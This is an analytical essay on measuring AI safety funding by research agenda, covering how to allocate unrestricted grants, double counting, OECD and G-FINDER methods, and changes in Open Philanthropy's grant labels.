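In Apollo's entry, deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. The five organisations' rows total $28.4 million, more than seven times the just under $3.9 million in entries with exact amounts under the review's interpretability heading. At least three of the five do interpretability research, but there is no way in the review to count any of their money under that heading.

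A reader can at least see that $10.3 million went to FAR AI and look up what FAR AI does. The authors are unhappy with the category. They note that much of the most interesting work ended up there, and they suspect that either their taxonomy or the tree structure is wrong.

Elsewhere, the review lists the same money twice. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has $2,642,273 under its own interpretability entry, and an agenda for detecting unusual behaviour inside models lists its funding as "some fraction" of $2,642,273. A human reader will understand this, but a program that extracts dollar amounts would count the grant twice. A commenter noticed that the spreadsheet version also listed CAIS under both its full name and its acronym, with mostly the same data, so summing the rows could overstate the total by $9.8 million.

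The review lists $4 billion for Anthropic, with the note "safety fraction unknown". This is the largest case of the general support problem, because investors were buying a share in the whole company. Without information from Anthropic, a coder cannot sensibly count any of the $4 billion toward an interpretability total.

The next edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, dropped the funding figures. Its *Methodology* page lists the change without giving a reason. The survey had grown from about 300 links the year before to about 800, and covered some 70 agendas. It also allowed the same people and work to appear in several places in the tree, which is convenient for papers but would amount to full counting if applied to grants.

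The team used language models to filter links and suggest an agenda for each, then reviewed and reclassified the results by hand, but some errors remained. One commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found that their group's entry had three working links with invented titles, and a critique whose web address was an obvious placeholder. Such errors are easy to notice in a reading list, but an invented grant amount would be harder to spot because it would look like any other number.

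### A coding of events

The newest coding, from 2026, lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Each row gives the year, actor, type of event, amount, source, compiler's confidence and one of 18 research directions, which the compiler also calls tracks.

Of the 323 events, 79 are itemised funding entries, worth $763.6 million in total. The compiler assigned $680.0 million of this to a track:

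| Track | Amount | Share of coded money |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building | $326.1 million | 48% |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million | 14% |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | 0.2% |
| All other tracks | $256.2 million | 38% |

The remaining $83.6 million is in rows for mixed technical work and one grant for AI capabilities.

The 79 entries for the whole field average nearly $10 million each. Many are bigger than any normal grant because they cover a whole programme or a funder's giving for a year. For example, the Canadian AI safety institute's five-year budget of 50 million Canadian dollars is a single entry, as is the Australian institute's four-year budget. The compiler recorded SFF's giving as yearly totals, which sum to $144.0 million. Only $83.6 million in the whole dataset is uncoded, so the compiler must have assigned at least $60 million of SFF's giving to specific tracks, even though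 each year's total covers many kinds of work.

Each row gets one track, so this is single coding of very large sums. Grants to Redwood Research, for example, count as AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users.

Single coding assigns all of an institute's funding to one track. About $76 million of the $96.7 million coded as evaluations is government money for the Canadian and Australian institutes, the EU AI Office and the American institute, although these bodies do other things besides testing models. The British institute's original £100 million, about $125 million at the compiler's exchange rate, is coded as field-building, even though its main work is also testing models and developing better tests. There is a good case for coding all of these institutes the same way, and moving the British row to evaluations would make that the largest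 track.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives the British institute $16 million for 2023 and 2024. The $125 million figure may differ because it covers a different period, or because one figure is an announced budget and the other is money provided so far. The compiler warns that some rows are stated programme budgets, and excludes venture capital and unfulfilled pledges from the grant totals. Counting pledges could overstate funding, as with the FTX Future Fund, which announced about $160 million at its launch but paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before it collapsed in November 2022.

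#### Government money and governance money

One of the compiler's main findings is that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Government rows in the dataset total about $339 million, or 44 per cent of the itemised money. They include entire multi-year budgets, while the philanthropic rows include only some of the grants. Open Philanthropy's itemised rows total $176.8 million, but the compiler's own yearly totals for it add up to $304.5 million.

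Coefficient Giving's count of $351 million for 2025 makes the finding hard to believe for recent years, because this one philanthropic funder committed more in a single year than the dataset records for all governments since 2005. Government funding has certainly grown, and the compiler is right that the field depends less on one donor than it did in 2020. But showing that government funding overtook philanthropy would require spreading the government budgets over the years they cover and adding the missing grants.

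The dataset also shows governance money rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, roughly 46 times as much. Comparing only those two years misses a $55 million grant from 2019, which the compiler mentions separately. Open Philanthropy gave the money over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Spread evenly, the grant would be $11 million a year from 2019 to 2023, more than the $10.3 million in the series for 2022. Much of the growth in governance money therefore came in one step in 2019, well before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which the compiler gives as the cause.

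### Did interpretability really receive $1.04 million?

The interpretability total is the easiest of these results to test, because a single grant can contradict it. The 2024 survey lists $2,642,273 for EleutherAI, which is two and a half times the dataset's total for interpretability grants from all funders over two decades.

Open Philanthropy's record confirms that it recommended $2,642,273 to EleutherAI over four years for Nora Belrose to research interpretability and hire others to help her, so a coder doesn't have to guess the topic. Assigning the whole grant to 2023 and 2024 overstates what EleutherAI could spend in that period. Dividing it evenly gives about $1.32 million for two years, which is still more than $1.04 million.

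Two other grants support the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University large language model interpretability research 2024* records $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau, a professor who studies how language models work internally. That amount also exceeds the dataset's total. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group interpretability work* records $737,000 for a group led by Atticus Geiger, though part of this pays for course materials and a mentorship programme, which would count as field-building under some codebooks.

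These three grants total $4,474,290. The EleutherAI and Northeastern grants can't be in the dataset's interpretability track, because each is larger than the whole track. The Geiger grant could already be included. Adding the missing grants brings the track's total to between $4.8 million and $5.5 million, after checking only three records from one funder.

The compiler's methods explain most of the gap. A list of 79 entries is too short to include every grant of one or two million dollars. Smaller interpretability grants are also hidden inside larger rows. For instance, SFF paid for Simplex's work, but a row with SFF's total for the year doesn't list that grant separately.

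The dataset also has no column for recipients. Their names appear only in free-text descriptions, so a reader can't sort by organisation and notice that EleutherAI's grant is missing. A recipient column would also make duplicates easier to spot.

The missing grants have a large effect on the compiler's most striking result. Interpretability's "scientific attention", measured by the number of papers that match a set of search terms, is supposedly about 37 times what its funding would predict. The prediction takes the average number of papers per dollar across the field and multiplies it by the track's dollars:

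attention factor = papers on the topic / (average papers per dollar × dollars for the topic)

Undercounting the grant dollars inflates the factor by the same multiple. Replacing $1.04 million with $4.8 million to $5.5 million, while holding the field average constant, lowers the factor from 37 to about 7 or 8. If more grants are missing, it would fall further. Interpretability may still produce more papers per grant dollar than other topics, especially since AI companies pay many of its researchers from their own budgets. But a funder who read that interpretability was 37 times "ahead" of its money and concluded that donors had ignored it would be relying on incomplete grant data.

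The totals also depend on whether investment is counted. The compiler left the $50 million that Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised from investors out of the grant totals because investors expect a return. This rule is sensible for a study of philanthropy, but a study of total funding for interpretability research should include the $50 million, which is about 48 times the dataset's interpretability total.

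### Larger lists without research agendas

More complete data exist, but they mostly describe funders and recipients. *Announcing Trace* introduces a database of over 4,500 grants, more than 700 funders and more than 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003. The grants total $2.8 billion, nearly four times the $763.6 million in the event dataset. Some amounts are rough estimates, which the database's makers included because they consider a guess more helpful than a blank. An analyst coding these grants by topic should keep the estimated amounts separate, because assigning topics also involves guesswork.

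*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* builds its total by adding up the donations of major funders. General support counts in full towards a funder's total whatever the grantee does with it, so a donor's yearly total can be accurate even when nobody knows how much of it went to interpretability. The method still requires a definition of AI safety. The overview counts research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and concentrates on funds connected with effective altruism and on the leading AI companies.

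*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, shows how much money the topic codings do not yet cover. It puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety funding at about $400 million across 226 grants. That is nearly three times the number of entries in the event dataset, which covers the whole field since 2005. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, moved about $60 million in 2025, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, moved about $30 million.

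For 2026, the digest also projects about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money would then fall from a little over 70 per cent in 2025 to about 56 per cent in 2026. These shares are approximate because some money appears in more than one row and many amounts are best guesses. Still, repeating the October 2024 exercise on Coefficient Giving's database alone would now cover less of the field than it did then, even if every grant were described well.

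The main differences in design between the four topic codings are as follows:

| Coding | Unit | How it assigns topics | Organisations with several agendas | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | Yearly spending of an organisation or project | Websites and grant abstracts | Estimates AI safety's share from the mix of projects | Few estimates can be checked |
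| October 2024 coding of Open Philanthropy | Grant | Mostly titles | "Multiple" code for grants with several topics | Missing recent grants and field-building |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | Research agenda | Starts with the agenda, then looks for money | "Miscellaneous", with the full amount | No figures for the largest agendas |
| 2026 event dataset | Event, including whole programmes and yearly totals | One track per row | Whole amount in one track, or left uncoded | Few entries and no recipient column |

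## General operating support: dividing unrestricted money among agendas

All 88 recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round are for general support. The fund lists the purpose of 48 of them, worth $20.6 million, only as "General support". The other 40, worth $13.7 million, are for general support of a named project, team or person. An analyst whose taxonomy has a "general support" category would put all $34.3 million there and none under topics such as interpretability or governance.

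The longer wording covers two situations. Many small projects have no charitable status and receive grants through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that accepts money on their behalf. The AI Policy Institute's $1,635,000, for example, goes through the Hack Foundation, and the purpose field is there just to identify the real recipient. The other situation is a grant to one part of a large organisation, such as the $1,022,000 to the RAND Corporation for general support of its Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND must spend that money on the centre, but its use within the centre is unrestricted.

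SFF's list has no topic field, and the round's three tracks (Main, Fairness and Freedom) can't be used as a substitute. The Fairness Track's evaluators recommended only $1.8 million, but applications aimed at fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million.

Coefficient Giving's records are more mixed. A run of 25 grants in the database of Open Philanthropy, apparently from early 2025, totals $27.9 million, with one amount missing. The share that counts as general support depends on the definition:

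| What counts as general support | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| "General Support" in the title | 3 | $8.74 million | 31% |
| The above, plus "operating expenses" or "operating costs" | 5 | $10.76 million | 39% |
| The above, plus titles that name only a lab or initiative | 8 | $17.01 million | 61% |

The last row adds $5,423,018 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and two grants for the InterACT Lab at Berkeley. Including them is debatable, since their descriptions may set limits that the titles leave out. But SFF calls its own $311,000 grant to what seems to be the same Oxford initiative "general support". An analyst who goes by those words alone would conclude that the two funders support the initiative differently, when they may only write titles differently.

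A run of 25 grants is also a small sample, and much larger grants followed within months. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists $11,510,081 over two years, awarded in April 2025. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a June grant of $25,649,888 to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. These two general-support grants total $37.2 million, more than the 25 combined, so the share for the full year could be well above 31 per cent.

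Much of this money is easy to code. METR, which tests what AI models can do, received $548,000 in general support from SFF, and a coder can put the whole grant under evaluations. Grants for "operating expenses" are just as easy to code when their descriptions name a single topic. Coders need an allocation rule only for organisations with several agendas, such as FAR AI ($919,000 from SFF) and the others that the 2024 survey of research agendas listed under "Miscellaneous".

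Which organisations count as multi-agenda depends on the taxonomy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy works on AI policy and standards, international governance, and compute governance (control over the computing power used for AI). If the taxonomy has a single governance category, all $11.5 million goes there. If it separates the three areas, the coder needs a rule for dividing the money.

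### The rules, applied to one organisation

Suppose a research organisation receives $3 million in general support, its entire income for the year. Of its 20 staff, 10 work on interpretability, 6 on evaluations and 4 on governance.

Some of the rules need more information. Each person costs $100,000, for a total of $2 million. The other $1 million pays for computing and other expenses, with $300,000 for interpretability, $600,000 for evaluations and $100,000 for governance. The organisation publishes 20 papers that year: 12 on interpretability, 3 on evaluations and 5 on governance. Without the grant, another donor would have paid for the interpretability work, but nobody would have paid for the rest.

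The results, in millions of dollars, are:

| Rule | Interpretability | Evaluations | Governance | Unallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a separate category | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Give all to the main agenda | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split equally | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Split by staff | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Split by spending | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Split by publications | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0 |
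| Assign what the money made possible | 0 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

Interpretability gets anything from nothing to $3 million, although all seven rows describe the same organisation in the same year.

Keeping the money in a separate "unallocated" category requires no guesswork. This category is for grants where the funder left the choice of work to the grantee, even if the coder knows exactly what the organisation does, whereas the "unclear" code is for work whose topic the coder couldn't find out. The drawback is that every topic total is too low, and by different amounts. An agenda pursued mostly within large organisations on general support will appear to receive less money than one made up of small projects, even if the two cost the same.

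Coding the whole grant to the main agenda assumes that the rest of the organisation's work is too small to matter, or that errors cancel out across many organisations. This is reasonable for a group with 19 interpretability researchers and one policy analyst. In the example, however, the rule assigns $3 million to interpretability when the organisation spent only $1.3 million on it. The rule is also unstable, because if three people moved from interpretability to evaluations, evaluations would have the largest team and the entire $3 million would switch categories. A codebook could reduce both problems by applying the rule only when at least, say, 80 per cent of staff work on one agenda.

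The results of an equal split depend on how finely the taxonomy divides the work, although the method is popular because it looks neutral. If the analyst separates evaluations into tests of what models can do and tests of what they tend to do, the organisation has four agendas instead of three. The total for evaluations then rises from $1 million to $1.5 million, while interpretability and governance each fall from $1 million to $750,000, even though the organisation hasn't changed. The rule also assigns a one-person side project as much money as a team of ten, so an organisation that lists every minor interest on its website will distort the totals.

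The evidence for splitting by staff is often public, because many small nonprofits list their teams. The method assumes that each person costs about the same and that an agenda's other costs are proportional to its headcount. In the example, it undercounts spending on evaluations by $300,000 because testing large models takes a lot of computing. Coders also have to decide how to count people who work on two agendas and operations staff, who work on none. The simplest way to handle operations staff is to leave them out of the count, which spreads their cost over the agendas in proportion to the researchers. Coders should use the staff list from the year of the spending, from an archived copy if necessary.

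Splitting by spending is better if the figures exist. It measures money directly, so it accounts for computing and differences in salary. But few organisations publish a budget by research agenda. Tax filings list expenses only by programme, and shared costs such as rent still need a rule for dividing them. When an organisation does provide figures, the coder should find out how it assigned shared costs, because a different method could easily move 10 or 20 per cent of the budget.

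Publications are easier to find, and because they are dated, they are useful for early years when no staff page survives. But counting them assumes that every paper costs the same and appears in the year of the work, when it may come out a year or more after the money was spent. Counting can also miss unpublished work, such as private briefings by governance staff or results that an evaluations team sends only to the company whose model it tested. In the example, evaluations has 30 per cent of the staff and 40 per cent of the spending but only 15 per cent of the papers.

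The last rule assigns the money to the work that would not have happened without it. In the example, the interpretability work would have been funded anyway, so the grant made $1.2 million of evaluations and $500,000 of governance possible. The remaining $1.3 million replaced money the other donor would have spent on interpretability, which that donor could then spend on anything. This is probably what a funder most wants to know, but it's also the hardest to find out. The coder has to establish what would have happened without the grant, usually by asking the grantee. Grantees have a reason to tell each donor that its money made the most appealing project possible, and if three donors each hear this about the same project, a dataset could count it three times.

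No rule is best for every organisation, but an equal split is hard to defend once the coder has seen a staff list. To chart what work the money paid for, the coder should divide it by spending where figures exist and by staff where they don't, and leave the rest unallocated. The "made possible" rule suits a detailed study of a few grants, where someone can interview the people involved.

### The least and the most an agenda can have received

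An analyst can also avoid choosing a rule and calculate limits. For agenda k:

minimum_k = R_k

maximum_k = R_k + U_k

R_k is the total of restricted grants for agenda k, and U_k is all the unrestricted money given to organisations that work on it. The minimum, R_k, is the agenda's funding if these organisations spent none of their unrestricted money on it, and the maximum, R_k + U_k, is its funding if they spent all of that money on it.

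Four of the 25 Open Philanthropy grants are restricted to benchmarks and similar tests of AI models, and they total $805,548. Epoch AI, which received one of them, also received $4,132,488 in general support. Evaluations therefore received between $0.8 million and $4.9 million, depending on how much of that general support is counted. If Timaeus counts as an evaluations organisation because it names new evaluations as its ultimate goal, the maximum rises to $6.5 million.

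The same method works for activities. In February 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received $441,613 for field-building and $2,995,207 in general support, according to Open Philanthropy. In another grant record, Open Philanthropy describes GovAI as doing governance research and helping to build the research community. Field-building therefore received between $441,613 and $3,436,820 from the two February grants, and research received between nothing and $2,995,207. Both grants are for governance, so their topic is clear.

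The limits are valid only if the coder has found every organisation that works on the agenda. If one is missing, the maximum is too low. Adding the maximums together is also a mistake, because it counts the same unrestricted dollars more than once. The invented organisation's three maximums add up to $9 million, three times its income.

The ranges are wide, but they allow a strict test of whether an agenda's funding grew. If the minimum in the later year is higher than the maximum in the earlier year, funding grew under every possible division of the general support. Suppose an agenda had $1 million in restricted grants and up to $2 million more in general support in the first year. To pass, it would need over $3 million in restricted grants in the second year. Most agendas would probably fail this test, and an agenda whose funder is switching to general support may fail even when its funding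 is growing.

Partial information narrows the range. If the invented organisation's accounts show that the grant paid the six evaluations staff, then evaluations received at least $600,000. The salaries of the other 14 people came to $1.4 million, so evaluations received at most $1.6 million. This range is much more useful than one from nothing to $3 million, and the coder can calculate it without deciding who used the computers.

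### How aid statistics divide pooled money

Governments that give foreign aid have the same problem on a larger scale. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects their aid figures, including contributions to multilateral agencies such as the World Food Programme. The OECD defines a core contribution as money that an agency's governing board may allocate as it sees fit within the agency's mandate. A donor keeps some control over an earmarked contribution, for instance by limiting it to a country or a theme. Core contributions correspond closely to general support, and earmarked contributions to restricted grants.

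Core contributions to multilateral agencies made up 31 per cent of official aid in 2016. The OECD says donors report this money as "unallocated" by country and sector because it goes into a pool and they don't know where it ends up. OECD statisticians use the agencies' own reports to estimate each donor's share of the spending, a method they call imputation.

OECD's *General issues* describes the calculation in three steps:

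1. For each agency, work out what percentage of its yearly spending from core resources went to each country.
2. Multiply those percentages by the donor's core contribution to the agency that year.
3. Add up the results for all agencies.

If the World Food Programme spends 10 per cent of its core resources in Sudan, and a donor contributes $50 million to those resources, the donor's imputed aid to Sudan through the programme is $5 million. This is the spending rule from the table, applied to countries instead of research agendas.

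The totals depend on the restriction to core resources in step 1, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a second donor gives the invented organisation $600,000 for evaluations, all of which is added to the evaluations budget. Evaluations now cost $1.8 million out of $3.6 million, or 50 per cent. If a coder applied that percentage to the $3 million of general support and then added the restricted $600,000, the total would be $2.1 million, which is more than evaluations cost. Counting only spending from unrestricted money gives 40 per cent, or $1.2 million, and adding the $600,000 gives the correct total of $1.8 million.

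The OECD imputes contributions for only about 20 agencies a year, which receive about 90 per cent of what donors give to multilateral bodies, and leaves out the rest. AI safety analysts could similarly ask the largest multi-agenda grantees for a breakdown of their spending and leave money given to small ones unallocated. Sending a few dozen emails would probably improve the totals more than spending weeks reading grant descriptions.

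Dividing the money by topic is harder than dividing it by country. The OECD has no regular method for sectors, although it has done the calculation for occasional studies, such as one on aid for water. The UK government applies the same formula to both countries and sectors. The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, has published software for sector estimates based on an OECD approach that was later discontinued. It warns that matching contributions to spending involves some subjectivity because the OECD's databases identify the same agency in different ways. Grant lists have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a project may appear under its own name in one list and under its fiscal sponsor's in another.

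For climate aid, the OECD averages spending shares over two years to smooth out fluctuations. It also counts money paid out instead of money promised, because multi-year agreements would make the yearly figures jump. Both adjustments suit AI safety, where adding four people to a team of 20 can change an agenda's share by a sixth or more, and grants often cover two or three years but appear under one date.

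The OECD describes its method as an approximation, since an agency doesn't necessarily spend a contribution in the year it arrives. The calculation also splits every core donor's money the same way, even if one funder supports an organisation for its interpretability research and another for its policy work. That seems fair in a study of what the money paid for, because neither funder controlled how the organisation used it, but it would be misleading in a study of what funders wanted.

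### A separate category for core funding

G-FINDER, a survey of spending on research into neglected diseases, takes the more cautious approach. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023) has a category called "core funding of a multi-disease R&D organisation". It covers unearmarked money for an organisation that develops products for several neglected diseases, when nobody knows how the organisation divided the money among them. The example is a donor that funds research into tuberculosis, Buruli ulcer (a skin infection) and leprosy at one organisation but doesn't know how much went to each.

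The category covers funding only when its division is unknown, so core funding for an organisation that works only on tuberculosis doesn't qualify. An AI safety codebook with the same condition would put METR's general support under evaluations and use the separate category only for organisations like FAR AI.

G-FINDER has another category, "other R&D", for projects on two or more diseases that can't be divided between them, such as a test that distinguishes malaria from meningitis in a patient with a fever. The use of this money is known, but the work has more than one subject. The AI equivalent would be a project that develops interpretability tools to use in evaluations. If a coder put this project in the same category as core funding, readers couldn't tell how much of the total could be assigned to single agendas if the records were better.

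Classifying research by where its product will be used settles some of these cases. For example, research on tuberculosis drugs in people with AIDS counts as tuberculosis drug research if it is a normal part of developing the drug. By this rule, the interpretability tools would go under evaluations. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it would systematically lower the total for any agenda whose main product is tools for others.

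Impact Global Health (2025) reports core funding under the heading "non-disease-specific", together with vector control, which targets disease-carrying animals such as mosquitoes, and technologies that serve many diseases. Readers can see the money without relying on a guess about which disease it helped, but every disease total leaves out some real spending. For AI safety, where general support can be a third or more of the money, this gap would be large, so an analyst who follows G-FINDER should also publish the minimum and maximum for each agenda.

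### Redwood Research before AI control

The 2026 event dataset codes grants to Redwood Research as AI control. Redwood received $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy over three years ($9.4 million for 2021, $10.7 million for 2022 and the rest for 2023), plus $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund in July 2022. The dataset's compiler dates Redwood's formal control agenda to 2023, but about $26.7 million of the $32.0 million total, or 83 per cent, came before that year.

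Redwood's papers from the time are about other topics. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an attempt to build a filter that would catch every description of an injury in stories written by a language model. The researchers searched for passages that fooled the filter and trained it on them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how a small language model identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. Redwood also ran training camps in machine learning, which most codebooks would count as field-building. Its main paper on control, *AI Control*, came out in December 2023.

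Dividing the $26.7 million in proportion to publications from 2021 and 2022 would therefore put most of it under robustness and interpretability. The exact division is uncertain, because a paper count is a poor measure of how many people worked on each project. Even if only a tenth of the money went to interpretability, that would be $2.67 million, over two and a half times the dataset's total for interpretability grants from all funders.

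The compiler's choice has some justification. The injury project was practice for preventing rare but disastrous failures by AI systems, which is close to the aim of control, and some of the money from 2022 probably paid for work in 2023. Someone estimating the cost of developing an organisation that could invent AI control might reasonably count all of the money. But a chart of yearly funding then shows donors paying for an agenda two years before anyone had set it out. The mistake comes from giving an organisation one permanent code. A table with a separate row for each organisation and year would fix it with little extra work.

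### MIRI before and after 2024

Such a table needs dates even for an old and well-known organisation like MIRI. MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematical research in 2013 and became best known for agent foundations. In 2024 it moved from technical research to communications and policy. Its general support looks the same in the grant lists before and after the 2024 change, so a coder who relies on MIRI's reputation will put the later money under the wrong topic.

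In 2025, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI and two grants totalling $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network. If a coder put MIRI's grant under agent foundations, the combined total would be $1,851,000, more than seven times the network's grants alone. The chart would show SFF funding agent foundations heavily, when most of the money was for an organisation that had stopped making technical research its priority.

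The $593,000 entry for the Eisenstat Research Program could cause the opposite mistake. Half of the money goes through MIRI and half through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor. A coder who classifies grants by receiving charity would treat about $296,500 as MIRI money and code it as policy, although its purpose is general support for a research programme. Project names should take priority over the names of the receiving charities.

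Grants that span a change in strategy have to be split. If a funder gave MIRI a two-year grant at the start of 2023, about half would have paid for work under the old strategy and half for work under the new one. Splitting by month is crude, since staff don't change jobs on the day an organisation announces a new strategy, but it's better than coding the whole grant by the year of the award.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

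A single general-support grant can determine the trend for a whole year. Open Philanthropy's funding for technical safety grew more than sixfold, from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017. The $30 million grant to OpenAI made up 69 per cent of the 2017 total, and without it the funding would have doubled, to $13.2 million.

The grant paid $10 million a year for three years. Counting only the first year's payment gives a 2017 total of $23.2 million, about three and a half times the 2016 figure. All three numbers are accurate for what they count, but only the $23.2 million is close to the money available for work in 2017.

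It is still unclear how much of the grant was for safety. OpenAI's main work was building more capable AI, so the main-agenda rule would put the whole grant outside safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate for the end of 2016 implies at most $450,000 a year for safety researchers. Three years at that level would have cost $1.35 million, or 4.5 per cent of the $30 million grant. OpenAI's safety team grew in those years, so the true cost was higher, but even ten times as much would be less than half the grant.

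Open Philanthropy also made the grant because it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. A coder who goes by what the money made possible could put the whole grant under governance, because it gave the funder some influence over how a leading AI company made decisions. This is a sensible reading of the funder's intention, but readers of a chart would be surprised to learn that the largest governance grant of 2017 was general support for an AI laboratory. It is best to leave the grant unallocated and show the 2017 totals with and without it.

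### When a restricted grant pays for something else

Even a restricted grant may not increase spending on its stated purpose, because money is fungible. The grantee must spend the grant on that purpose, but if it would have funded the work anyway, it can move its own money elsewhere.

When the second donor gave the invented organisation $600,000 for evaluations, the evaluations budget rose by the full amount, from $1.2 million to $1.8 million. The organisation had already planned to spend $1.2 million of its general support on evaluations, so it could instead have used the grant to cover half of that and moved $600,000 of general support to governance. The evaluations budget would have stayed at $1.2 million, while the governance budget would have grown from $500,000 to $1.1 million. The organisation could still have truthfully reported to the donor that it spent the whole grant on evaluations,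 even though only governance had gained money.

The other donor's restricted grant also changes how the first donor's grant is coded, although the first donor has done nothing differently. Only $600,000 of the $3 million in general support now pays for evaluations, so the OECD method assigns 20 per cent of it to evaluations instead of 40 per cent.

There is a limit to how much money an organisation can move in this way. If R is the restricted grant and P is the unrestricted money that the organisation would otherwise have spent on the same work, then

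smallest possible increase = max(0, R − P)

The $600,000 grant might not raise spending on evaluations at all. A restricted grant of $2 million would raise it by at least $800,000, because the organisation had only $1.2 million of its own money to move elsewhere. If the organisation would never have started a project without the grant, P is zero and the whole grant is new spending.

In practice, an organisation may not be able to move money so freely. Evaluations researchers can't quickly become policy analysts, and a manager who has promised a funder a bigger evaluations team will usually try to build one. Money is probably most fungible when a small restricted grant goes to an organisation with a lot of general support for the same work. GovAI's grants from February 2025 fit this description. If GovAI would have spent at least $441,613 of its general support on field-building anyway, the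 restricted grant may not have added any field-building.

The minimum for each agenda, R_k, therefore describes what donors paid for, not how much extra work their grants caused. An analyst could estimate the extra work by comparing the organisation's spending on the agenda before and after the grant, but even a large increase might have happened without the grant.

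## When category labels change over time

If a chart shows $10 million for a category one year and nothing the next, the funder may have stopped paying for the work. But the chart can show the same drop even though the work lost no funding. The funder may have renamed the category or moved the grants to another one, or researchers may have begun to call the work something else.

If the funder only renamed the category, the analyst can treat the old and new categories as one continuous series. If the funder moved grants between categories, the analyst has to trace which grants moved where. A change in researchers' vocabulary is the hardest to notice, because the funder's labels may stay the same.

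### Open Philanthropy's labels

For years Open Philanthropy labelled most of its AI grants "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It had a separate label, "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", for building a community of people who work to improve the long-run future. The community-building label changed first. A spring 2024 version of Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gives it as the team's former name, and an older copy of the grants list still has it on grants from December 2022, so the change came between those dates. *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 2022) uses a third name for the team.

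Open Philanthropy also changed the labels on old grants. In January 2022 it recommended $2,320,000 to Should We Studio for video production. The older copy lists this grant under effective altruism community growth, while a 2025 copy from Open Philanthropy lists it, with the same title and amount, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The label on a $730,000 grant for the magazine *Asterisk* changed in the same way.

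This makes trends easier to chart, since every year in the newer copy has the same label. A false break appears only if an analyst joins an old download to a new one, which makes it look as if community growth funding stopped and capacity building funding began. But the newer copy no longer shows what the funder called the work when it made the grant. Some grant titles still include the old name. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects*, an $85,000 grant from July 2022, has the old name in its title and the new one as its focus area.

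Even the older copy doesn't reliably show the original labels. It has "(Longtermism)" on a July 2016 grant of $1,035,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, but the word "longtermism" only came into use around 2017, so someone must have relabelled the grant before that copy was made.

The AI label changed less. A $50,532 grant to GovAI for a workshop in 2022 is labeled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in both the older copy and a 2025 copy from Open Philanthropy. GovAI's nine other grants have the same label in the 2025 copy.

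#### The split in November 2025

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it explained that it had turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could support. The AI area became the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving split its capacity building work between that fund and a new Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which also supports work that cuts across different risks. The team, its structure and what it worked on stayed the same. Money labelled as AI funding could therefore rise without any change in what the funder was paying for.

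The rise in the AI total could be large, because the two old areas were about the same size. By May 2025 Open Philanthropy had given more than $450 million through the AI area, and it put capacity building at more than $440 million. If half of the capacity-building money counted as AI funding under the new arrangement, the AI total would rise 49 per cent, from $450 million to $670 million. The one-half share is hypothetical, and the real share depends on how one classifies more than 1,270 grants.

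Some of those grants are easy to place. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy listed $200,000 for an AI safety conference and $165,000 for a summer programme on transformative AI under capacity building, and both would fit the AI fund. A $244,728 grant for a fellowship programme at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory could fit either fund.

It is less clear whether the funder relabelled old grants again after the split. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists a $6,650,000 grant for building the fields of AI safety research and governance. The grant still has the capacity-building label, although its purpose fits the AI fund. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* gives the same label to $7,783,000 from 2022. Neither entry uses a new fund's name, though the site already calls the funder Coefficient Giving.

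In early 2025, Open Philanthropy listed its $4,132,488 general support grant to Epoch AI under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists it under "Global Catastrophic Risks", the broader heading that Open Philanthropy used for AI, biosecurity, forecasting and capacity building, though the description still places the grant in the AI focus area. The site marks the entry as needing attention. The funder may have changed the label, or whoever exported the data may have picked up the broader heading by accident. Either way, an analyst who filters this copy for the AI label will miss a grant that made up 15 per cent of the money in the run of 25 grants from early 2025.

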